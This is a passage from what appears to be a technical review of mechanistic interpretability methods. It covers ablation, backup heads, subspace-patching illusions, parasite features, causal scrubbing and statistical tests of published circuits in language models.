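Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers can also test necessity by giving the component a corrupted value in a normal run, and sufficiency by copying its value from a normal run into a corrupted one. In an OR gate, either input is sufficient, so neither is necessary. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are active, so each input is necessary but not sufficient.

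The name task has examples of both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied the clean activation of one name mover into runs on corrupted prompts, which used three unrelated names. This raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head did. Giving the same head its corrupted activation in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. So this head can supply much of the answer, but the model hardly needs it. By contrast, corrupting the heads that detect the repeated name did noticeable harm, but restoring them in a corrupted run did almost nothing, because their signal is useful only when other heads are also working normally.

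A search that uses only one of these tests will therefore miss part of the mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that corrupting parts of a clean run can recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoring parts of a corrupted run does the opposite. Either test can find components whose effects are additive.

The result also depends on the order of the search. Suppose an algorithm tests an OR gate by removing A first. The output doesn't change, so the algorithm discards A. B now looks essential, so the algorithm keeps it. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same model, each of which passed its test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes something similar for entire circuits, where a search on varied inputs returns different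 but functionally interchangeable circuits.

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small. If only the restoring search found a connection, they classified it as part of an OR gate. Removing one such connection had little effect, as expected, and almost all the connections into each gate came from heads with the same function. But the classification is reliable only if both searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise, some additive connections are misclassified.

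Neither test shows that a circuit is the only one. Each of the 85 circuits in the earlier XOR network was sufficient, and the 87% score for the name circuit is likewise evidence of near-sufficiency, not of necessity. (A later section covers statistical tests of these properties in known circuits.)

### What joint removal can settle

Write E(A) for the drop in performance from ablating A, and E(A, B) for the drop from ablating both components. The interaction between them is

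I = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

For the OR gate, the interaction is I = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For an AND gate, it is I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the individual effects add up to the joint effect, I = 0. A positive interaction is therefore a sign of redundancy, which testing components one at a time can't reveal.

Large positive interactions do occur. Gong and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied transformers on reversing and sorting sequences, and found that ablating a group of early-layer components together did 14 times the damage expected from ablating each one alone.

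Such a result shows that the group matters and that its members can partly compensate for one another. It doesn't show which of them performs the function in a normal run, so the test of holding one component fixed is useful. Ablating many heads at once can also break a model for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so the experiment needs a control that, at minimum, ablates a random set of the same size.

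Removing more of a model doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, so ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

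The main limitation is the number of combinations. With 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Nobody would find the set of 11 heads, three name movers and eight backups, by trying every combination. Wang and colleagues found it because they already had a hypothesis about the name movers.

Gong and colleagues' method uses the same shortcut. Once the name movers are known, scoring the other 141 heads takes two runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per prompt. But the method tests candidates one at a time, so it can miss backups that form an OR gate with each other. If either of two dormant backups could do the whole job, ablating the name movers and one backup still leaves the other, so both get a score of zero.

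### "A backup hid the effect"

Suppose someone claims that head X copies the name, but ablating X changes nothing. If the claim was that the output would change without X, it is false, whatever the reason. The defender may reply that X supplies the name in ordinary runs, but a backup took over when X was ablated. This is a different claim about dependence, and it could well be true, since something very similar happens with the name movers.

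If the defender names the backup, Y, researchers can check the claim. Y should contribute more once X is ablated, and ablating both should make the model fail at the task. Researchers also need to ablate Y alone, because ablating both would cause the same failure if the model relied only on Y and X were irrelevant. If the claim is true, ablating X while holding Y at its normal value should also impair the model's performance.

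Any of these predictions could fail, and some have. The three heads whose effects stayed the same without the name movers had been labeled "backup" since 2022, and the newer measurements are evidence against that label. The predictions held for the eight documented heads as a group. When Gong and colleagues also kept the LayerNorm scaling at its normal values, the backups retained about 80% of their increase in effect, so rescaling cannot explain most of the increase.

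If the defender doesn't name a backup, the claim is only that some set of components would compensate. Ablating enough heads will break the task, but this would happen even if X were irrelevant. A search that finds no backup doesn't refute the claim, because there are always more combinations to try. The same excuse could also protect a false claim. If someone claimed that a head with no part in the task copies the name, ablating it would change nothing, and "a backup hid the effect" would explain this just as well as it does for X.

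Self-repair is a less plausible excuse when an ablation has no effect at all. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete, so most important heads still have some measurable effect when ablated. They add that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, which most circuit studies use.

A defender who doesn't yet know where the backup is, as Wang and colleagues didn't before they looked, can specify a search beforehand and agree to drop the claim if it finds nothing. In GPT-2 small, a reasonable search would be to ablate X and score each of the other 143 heads. This would wrongly reject the claim if X had two interchangeable backups. A defender who suspects this could also search pairs of heads, which adds 10,153 combinations.

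## Interventions that create the dependence they report

Ablation can hide a real dependence, as when backup heads take over from the name movers. Other interventions can create a dependence that the unedited model doesn't have. The output then changes as the hypothesis predicts, but only because the edit activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for that purpose.

An intervention can create the dependence it reports when researchers edit one direction within an activation instead of replacing the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such an edit can have the intended effect on the model's output even if the model never uses that direction.

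### Patching along one direction

A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Ordinary activation patching moves the point to where it was on another input. Subspace patching moves it only along a chosen direction v. If a_A and a_B are the activations on inputs A and B, and v has length 1, patching from A into B gives

a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B)v

The result matches A along v, and matches B in every direction at right angles to v.

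Suppose there are only two dimensions. The horizontal one is disconnected, meaning that it differs between A and B but nothing later in the network uses it. The vertical one is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every normal input but the output would change if it weren't. Let A be at (−1, 0) and B at (1, 0). Patching either the horizontal value or the whole activation from A into B gives (−1, 0), which doesn't change the output. Patching only the vertical value changes nothing, because it is 0 in both.

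Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. A's position along v is −1/√2 and B's is 1/√2, so the patch moves B by (−1, −1), to (0, −1). The vertical value is now −1, which no input produces, and the output changes. Only the patch connects the horizontal dimension, which carries the information about the input, to the vertical dimension, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues also built a network of three hidden neurons where this looks like a perfect result. On input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Normally, only the third neuron contributes to the output. But patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal of the first two neurons changes the values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if one had patched the third neuron.

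### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to the name task in GPT-2 small. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name mostly do this by signalling whether it came first or second. The researchers looked for this position signal in two places between those heads and the name movers. One was an MLP layer, a block of neurons that transforms the activations at each position in the text. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

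In each place they used distributed alignment search to train a direction that would make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed, where 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average:

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
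| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations affect nothing downstream. The learned direction relied heavily on these dimensions. In the residual stream, every dimension can affect some later component. When Makelov and colleagues took the direction learned there and removed the part that the name movers don't read, most of the effect survived.

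The MLP result held on test prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so it wasn't simple overfitting. Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP layer with random weights, taking the change that the patch caused in that layer's output and adding it to the real layer's output. They found a direction with an even stronger effect. Since the search also succeeds with random weights, finding such a direction is no evidence that the real layer carries the position signal.

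They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along such a direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may also explain why ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights, can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another reading of the name result. The MLP layer might contain two directions that both carry the position signal but have opposite effects, so that they cancel unless a patch changes only one. The two diagonals in the two-dimensional example cancel in this way. They consider this reading unlikely because it would imply that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair.

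### The reply

Several researchers who developed distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that using disconnected dimensions is not in itself a fault. Activations vary with the input in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents a variable correctly will often overlap with the ignored ones.

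They illustrate this with the three-neuron network. The third neuron is plainly the right answer, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the correct direction.

This calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, would make the loss even larger, but in this network rescaling restores the output to 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. So the toy network can't show that the test works, and the evidence has to come from GPT-2.

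Wu and colleagues also question that evidence. They judge an explanation by how well it predicts and controls the model's behaviour under intervention, and a patch that switches 4.2% of answers fails by that standard. Their own search gave about the same results, 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, so someone relying on IIA would have looked in the right place. They add that the logit difference can exaggerate an edit's effect. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without switching the answer, since several components usually share a signal and three with this effect would be enough to switch it.

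The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Success then shows only that the patch can make the model return the other prompt's answer, and many directions could probably do that.

Wu and colleagues are right that a successful patch along v supports a claim about the effect of patching along v, whatever dimensions v uses. The dispute matters for the further claim that the unedited model passes the signal through v, which the random layer shows a successful patch can't establish. Requiring high IIA would have excluded the MLP direction, but the three-neuron network shows that a pathway created by the patch can also give complete control.

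### An inert neuron

A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), reports manufactured pathways with high scores in language models. Its team includes all four researchers who proved the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps. The paper begins with a thought experiment.

Suppose a language model makes English verbs agree with their subjects, continuing "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". At some layer, one direction influences whether the verb is singular or plural. We then add a neuron to that layer. Its value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

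An alignment map can still use a direction halfway between the new neuron and the verb-number direction. Patching along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model favour "are". By the usual reasoning, this would show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, which is false of English and of this model. The same thing can happen in real models without an added neuron, because their activations already separate inputs by many properties that play no part in a given task.

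Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients as follows:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. Activations lie beyond a threshold D on one side for inputs with the property, and beyond −D on the other side for inputs without it.
- A steering direction controls some aspect of the output. Whenever an activation lies beyond a threshold S along it, the output has one form, and beyond −S it has the other.

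A parasite feature is the apparent variable that results when a map joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction that is causally independent of it. The only imprecise term in this definition is "causally independent". Sutter and colleagues offer two signs of independence. One is that the two properties are unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't affect the boundary that the other sets.

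### When a linear map can join them

With a linear map, swapping one coordinate from input A into input B changes the activation to

h_B + [r·(h_A − h_B)]w

The map reads the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along w. r can be the discriminative direction and w the steering direction, with whatever strength k is needed, where k is the distance moved along the steering direction per unit of difference read.

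A swap between inputs from different classes has to change the output. The difference read is more than 2D, so the activation moves by more than 2Dk. To be sure of crossing the boundary from any starting point, it must move by at least m + S, where m is the greatest distance of any ordinary activation from zero along the steering direction. A swap within a class has to leave the output alone. If s is the greatest difference within a class, and g is the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold, then sk must be less than g. A suitable k exists whenever

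(m + S)/(2D) < g/s

Suppose D = 1 and s = 0.2. Along the steering direction, let S = 1 and let every activation be between 2 and 3 units from zero, so m = 3 and g = 1. Then k can be anything between 2 and 5. The condition is easiest to meet when the classes are far apart and each has little spread, and it can hold even if the network does not connect the two directions.

Sutter and colleagues prove that under these conditions the hypothesised algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network. The proof also requires the network's outputs to match the algorithm's on ordinary inputs, because it treats an unchanged output as the correct result of a swap within a class. A model that does addition meets this requirement, but a model that uses English verbs correctly doesn't follow a rule linking gender to number, so for that rule the evidence has to come from the experiment.

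Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, which makes parasite features harder to find. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify a small difference. Rotations can still find parasite features when the classes are far enough apart. The corresponding theorem for rotations requires D > m + S and a limit on the spread within each class. In the example, D would have to be more than 4 instead of 1.

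### Verb agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in pretrained models. Their map rotates the activation and then stretches two of the new coordinates, so it has only slightly more freedom than a rotation. They swapped one of those two coordinates at a single position in the residual stream.

The first task used singular subjects and a made-up rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new ones. In Pythia-1B, swaps with the new map had strong effects across layers, more so than swaps with a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer, the new map made the target verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the two maps did about equally well,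 at around 12 times. Sutter and colleagues leave the reason open, but ordinary rotations may be picking out parasite features there too.

Nobody would propose that rule, so a parasite feature for it does no harm. The second task uses a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for whether to carry a 1 into the tens column when it adds two-digit numbers. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry but adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so if the variable exists, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations. Using their map, Sutter and colleagues found a direction with the predicted effect, most reliably at layer 20.

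They then ran three further tests on the addition result:

- They trained new maps to make the same carry information change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version worked on at least 96.6% of tests.
- They ablated the two-dimensional plane that the map used. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random planes.
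- They moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded the outputs. Ordinary inputs separated along one diagonal according to whether they needed a carry, while the output changed along the other diagonal.

The first result is the most informative. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so if a map can make the carry add 7, a high score for adding 10 is no evidence that the model has a carry variable at that place. It isn't evidence against one either, and Sutter and colleagues note that the model might represent the carry in a non-linear form.

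The ablation is harder to interpret. The fall in accuracy is tiny but larger than the typical variation among random planes (0.13 points), so the plane may matter slightly. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that another part of the model may also be compensating.

As a comparison, they ran the plane test on real subject-verb agreement. There, the ordinary inputs already lay in the regions that produce their own verb forms, so the same direction separated the inputs and changed the output.

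Another task concerned the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The map made the choice between "positive" and "negative" depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. Swapping between the two categories made the target label about 37 times as likely relative to the other label, on average. But swaps within a category also shifted the output, so the output didn't depend on the category alone.

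### How parasite features differ from the earlier illusion

In the earlier illusion, the direction that separates the inputs has no downstream effect, but in a parasite feature that direction may carry information the model uses for another purpose, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Removing disconnected dimensions would then leave the direction in place.

The steering direction can also be active in normal runs. The number direction takes plural values whenever the subject is plural, so a patched activation may be one that often occurs in the model, though not with this input. The dormant direction in the earlier illusion, by contrast, has to be set to a value that no normal input produces.

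Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in the residual stream, since no earlier component can bypass a patch there at the same position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice to defend its patching results. But Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features in the residual stream, so searching there isn't enough protection. A better defence of the results in *Decomposing Representation Space* is that the paper chose its subspaces to be statistically independent of one another instead of training them to change the output.

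Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. This partly answers Wu and colleagues, because the objection now depends on the two directions being causally unrelated rather than on disconnected dimensions. We can be confident of that for gender and verb number, but we can't assume it for the carry and the tens digit, because the experiment was supposed to find out whether the model connects them.

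### Checking which pathway an edit uses

One check is to compare the learned edit with patching the whole activation, which involves no training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of patching an activation's orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-dimensional example, the two diagonals have equal and opposite effects, which add up to zero.

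Such excesses are common. Copying the whole of the last activation before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz used film reviews to train a direction in that activation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, and patching the direction moved the answer three times as far as changing the input did. The standard training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed the objective to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models. Earlier in the network, they also found effects with the standard method at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

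This check should catch the gender map. "The man" and "the woman" both take singular verbs, so copying the whole activation shouldn't make a plural verb more likely. The check is less useful for addition, where the whole activation may contain other information about the answer besides the carry. An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. In the name task, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful removed 140.7% of the logit difference, more than the 123.6% for the whole residual stream. A manufactured pathway could also pass the check if it was trained to produce an effect of the right size.

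Researchers can also check whether the edit produces an unusual activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions often do, and distinguishes harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. It proposes a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to normal ones, but says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a patched activation if it is far from normal and labels it pernicious if it also has a sizeable effect on the output. That rule doesn't test whether the effect came through the wrong pathway.

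Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such measures by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a pronoun task, distance from the nearest normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that edits that worked through the planted pathways were, if anything, closer to normal.

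Liu and Chen got better results by looking downstream. After the edit, they restricted each later MLP neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. Some of that success is almost guaranteed, because one type of planted pathway consists of new neurons that are normally silent, and the restriction switches them off. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version that also accounts for combinations did better in most cases, but not on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57).

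The same weakness probably applies to parasite features. If a patch moves the activation along the model's ordinary verb-number direction, later neurons may respond just as they do to a real plural subject, leaving nothing unusual to detect.

Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. When they forced the search in Qwen2.5-7B to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successful edits on subject–verb agreement relied on unusual activity. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia can't rule out pathways that stay within normal ranges.

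A more direct check is to identify which components write to the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their residual-stream direction. The heads known to send the position signal do write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but the check requires already knowing the circuit, and a researcher who is patching to find the circuit doesn't yet know which heads to examine.

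## Stating a hypothesis so that an experiment can refute it

A researcher may learn little from a well-designed intervention if the hypothesis doesn't rule anything out. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too rarely stated claims that could turn out to be false.

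### Strengthening a weak claim

To show how to improve a hypothesis, Leavitt and Morcos rewrote a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves. They gave four versions:

- **Very weak:** Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nothing could count against this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here.
- **Weak:** If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This could be false, but some neurons might be selective by chance, and they might exist without mattering.
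- **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- **Strong:** Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons.

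The strong version predicts where the damage will appear and how it will vary, and it includes a rival explanation that predicts something different. But it doesn't specify how closely the damage has to follow selectivity, so an analyst could count a weak trend as a success. Leavitt and Morcos also describe the strong version as separating necessity from sufficiency, but both experiments remove something, so they mainly test necessity.

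Some claims need a new kind of experiment, such as the claim that networks need selective neurons, which respond differently to different classes of image. Ablating a selective neuron can't test this claim, because the network learned to work with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary, and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

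A prediction that could fail is still a poor test if it would almost always succeed even when the hypothesis is false. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) therefore recommends "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would probably fail if the mechanism it proposes were absent. One way to check a test's severity is to try it on a system whose design is known.

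A more extreme intervention isn't necessarily a stricter test. In *Poking and editing the circuits*, most candidate circuits in a tiny network passed the test when the experimenters pushed an activation far outside its normal range. This is probably because the neurons' outputs level off at extreme values, so all the circuits behaved alike.

### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, points out that ablation is good at testing which components matter, but not what information each one processes. Their method tests both. *Causal Scrubbing*, the version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, explains the method with a model that receives three numbers and determines whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number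 is above 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the two results with "or", and C is irrelevant.

1. **Write the hypothesis as a graph.** Each node is a quantity, such as "the first number is above 3", and arrows show which quantities depend on which. The researcher draws the model's own computation as a second graph and matches the nodes.
2. **Derive the swaps that shouldn't matter.** Suppose the input is 5, 6, 7. If A checks only whether the first number is above 3, the researcher can replace A's activation with the one it has on 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation can come from any input at all.
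3. **Make the swaps together.** The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each node in the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which that node has the same value as on the original input. It then repeats this for whatever feeds into the node. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get their activations from random inputs.
4. **Measure how much performance survives.** The usual score compares the loss after the swaps with the model's normal loss and with its loss when the labels are shuffled:

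recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_normal)

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should do no harm and the score should be close to 100%.

The activations come from real inputs, rather than being set to zero or an average, because the claim is usually that a component carries no relevant information, not that the model would work equally well without it.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that the nesting never goes wrong. The score was 88% after adding details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% after adding details about the third head instead, and 72% after adding both.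 Scores fall as a hypothesis becomes more specific because it implies more swaps. The test of the most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The team also tested the two-head circuit that continues A B C A B with C, in a two-layer model. The simple account recovered only 35% of performance on text where this kind of copying was likely to help. The score rose to 86% when the team allowed information to take more routes, for example by letting the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

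A score of 35% is good evidence against the simple account as a full explanation. A score of 86% is much harder to interpret because nobody had set a pass mark. An explanation with that score might be right apart from some minor factors, or too incomplete to rely on. A member of the team wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." One of the method's creators later said these results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. However, another researcher reported that an existing account of networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

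The analyst also chooses how detailed the hypothesis is. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one box implies no swaps inside it, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. Researchers who keep adding routes until the score rises are fitting the hypothesis to the data, and they need new data to test the final version.

### How a false hypothesis can score 100%

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applied the method to small programs whose workings were known. The method often worked well. For example, when a program added four digits in a particular order, hypotheses with more errors about that order scored worse. But false hypotheses could pass if the program made mistakes.

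In one example, the program should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, with equal probability. It adds them correctly but then adds another 2, so its answer is always wrong by 2. Someone claims that the program ignores the last number. The claim is false, but if it were true, swapping in the last number from another input would make no difference. Suppose the other numbers add up to 12:

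| Last number | Number swapped in | Right answer | Output after the swap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

The average error is (2 + 0 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2, the same as before. Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100% of performance. In the second row, the swap happens to correct the program's mistake, which offsets the extra error in the fourth. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends checking the error on each input, which would show that half of the errors had changed.

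If the program didn't add the extra 2, its normal error would be 0 and the swaps would raise the average to 1. Shuffled labels would give an error of about 5.8, so the false hypothesis would recover about 83%. Someone would notice the mistake only if they expected a score well above 83%. The three hypotheses about the bracket checker scored 88%, 84% and 72%.

Redwood Research lists other ways a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass. Some models contain components that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply, but these components hurt performance on inputs where it does. If the hypothesis omits them, the random swaps remove that harm, which can offset the loss of something useful that the hypothesis also omits.

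Features that always occur together are another problem, because hypotheses about either one imply the same swaps. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a model translating English into Spanish that has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Scrubbing can't distinguish these readings without examples of female doctors or men in other jobs.

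Causal scrubbing also tests only swaps that should leave performance unchanged. A hypothesis can list an idle component as important without being penalized, since swapping that component's activations has no effect. Interchange interventions can catch this error because they include swaps that should change the output. When a reader suggested adding such tests to causal scrubbing, the reply was that they might put the model into an abnormal state and so reject a correct hypothesis.

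Redwood Research itself proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. This should expose many omissions. It might not help with the program that adds 2, because the correct hypothesis also gives an average error of 2.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score is easier to interpret when compared with a stated standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents five tests for circuits. Each test has a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher rejects if the data would be unlikely under it. The threshold for "unlikely" was 5%, a common choice.

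Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on any input: |P(the circuit scores higher) − 0.5| < 0.1.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on an input has no statistical relationship with the full model's score.
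- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis, for each connection in the circuit, is that removing it has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant connection would at least 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues get their irrelevant connections by adding random paths to the circuit.

In these tests the null hypothesis is the desirable result, so the circuit passes if the data don't reject it. The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones, and it passes if the data do reject the null hypothesis:

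- **Sufficiency.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit matches the full model's performance better than a random circuit does at most 90% of the time.
- **Partial necessity.** The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four were from published work: the two-head copying circuit, the name circuit in GPT-2 small, a GPT-2 circuit that picks a later year to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in code documentation.

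| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs (2) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported |
| Copying | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Variable names | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Fail |

The last column uses random circuits of the same size drawn from the whole model. When Shi and colleagues drew them only from outside the circuit being tested, all four published circuits passed. The "unclear" entry is there because the paper's main results list the variable-name circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from irrelevant ones.

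No published circuit came close to equivalence. The name circuit did best, outperforming the full model on 24% of inputs, while the copying circuit did so on 3%. Removing about half the connections in the later-year circuit, or a fifth of those in the name circuit, had little effect on how well that circuit matched the model. Still, the two circuits in GPT-2 matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two did better than random circuits containing 30%.

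The failures are more informative than some of the passes. A circuit that passes an ideal test may be ideal, or the dataset may be too small to reveal its faults. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real fault. The copying circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but the dataset had only 40 passages.

The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of a difference. A circuit fails if it is slightly worse than the model on every input, but passes if it is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half.

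After seeing the results, an analyst could still change the ablation method, the performance score or the size of the random circuits. Shi and colleagues warn that people could misuse the tests by trying different options until a circuit passes. The tests also concern only which connections belong to the circuit, so they can't refute a false account of what those connections compute.

They also don't test whether a circuit is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit harmed a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Ablating these shared components did much more damage than a random ablation of the same size, so they matter, but it is misleading to call them "the circuit for" any one task.

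### Unit tests for specificity

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) proposes a set of checks, which it calls mechanistic unit tests, for this problem. Each one tests a claim that intervening on some circuit or feature changes a particular behaviour, much as a programmer's unit test checks one small piece of software.

Suppose someone claims that a feature represents a reviewer's approval of a film, because raising it makes a model classify reviews as positive. The four checks might then work like this:

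- **Nuisance rewrites** change the wording but keep the meaning. The effect should survive when "great" becomes "a joy from start to finish".
- **Matched negatives** keep most of the wording but remove the property. A feature for approval should not respond to "not great" as it does to "great".
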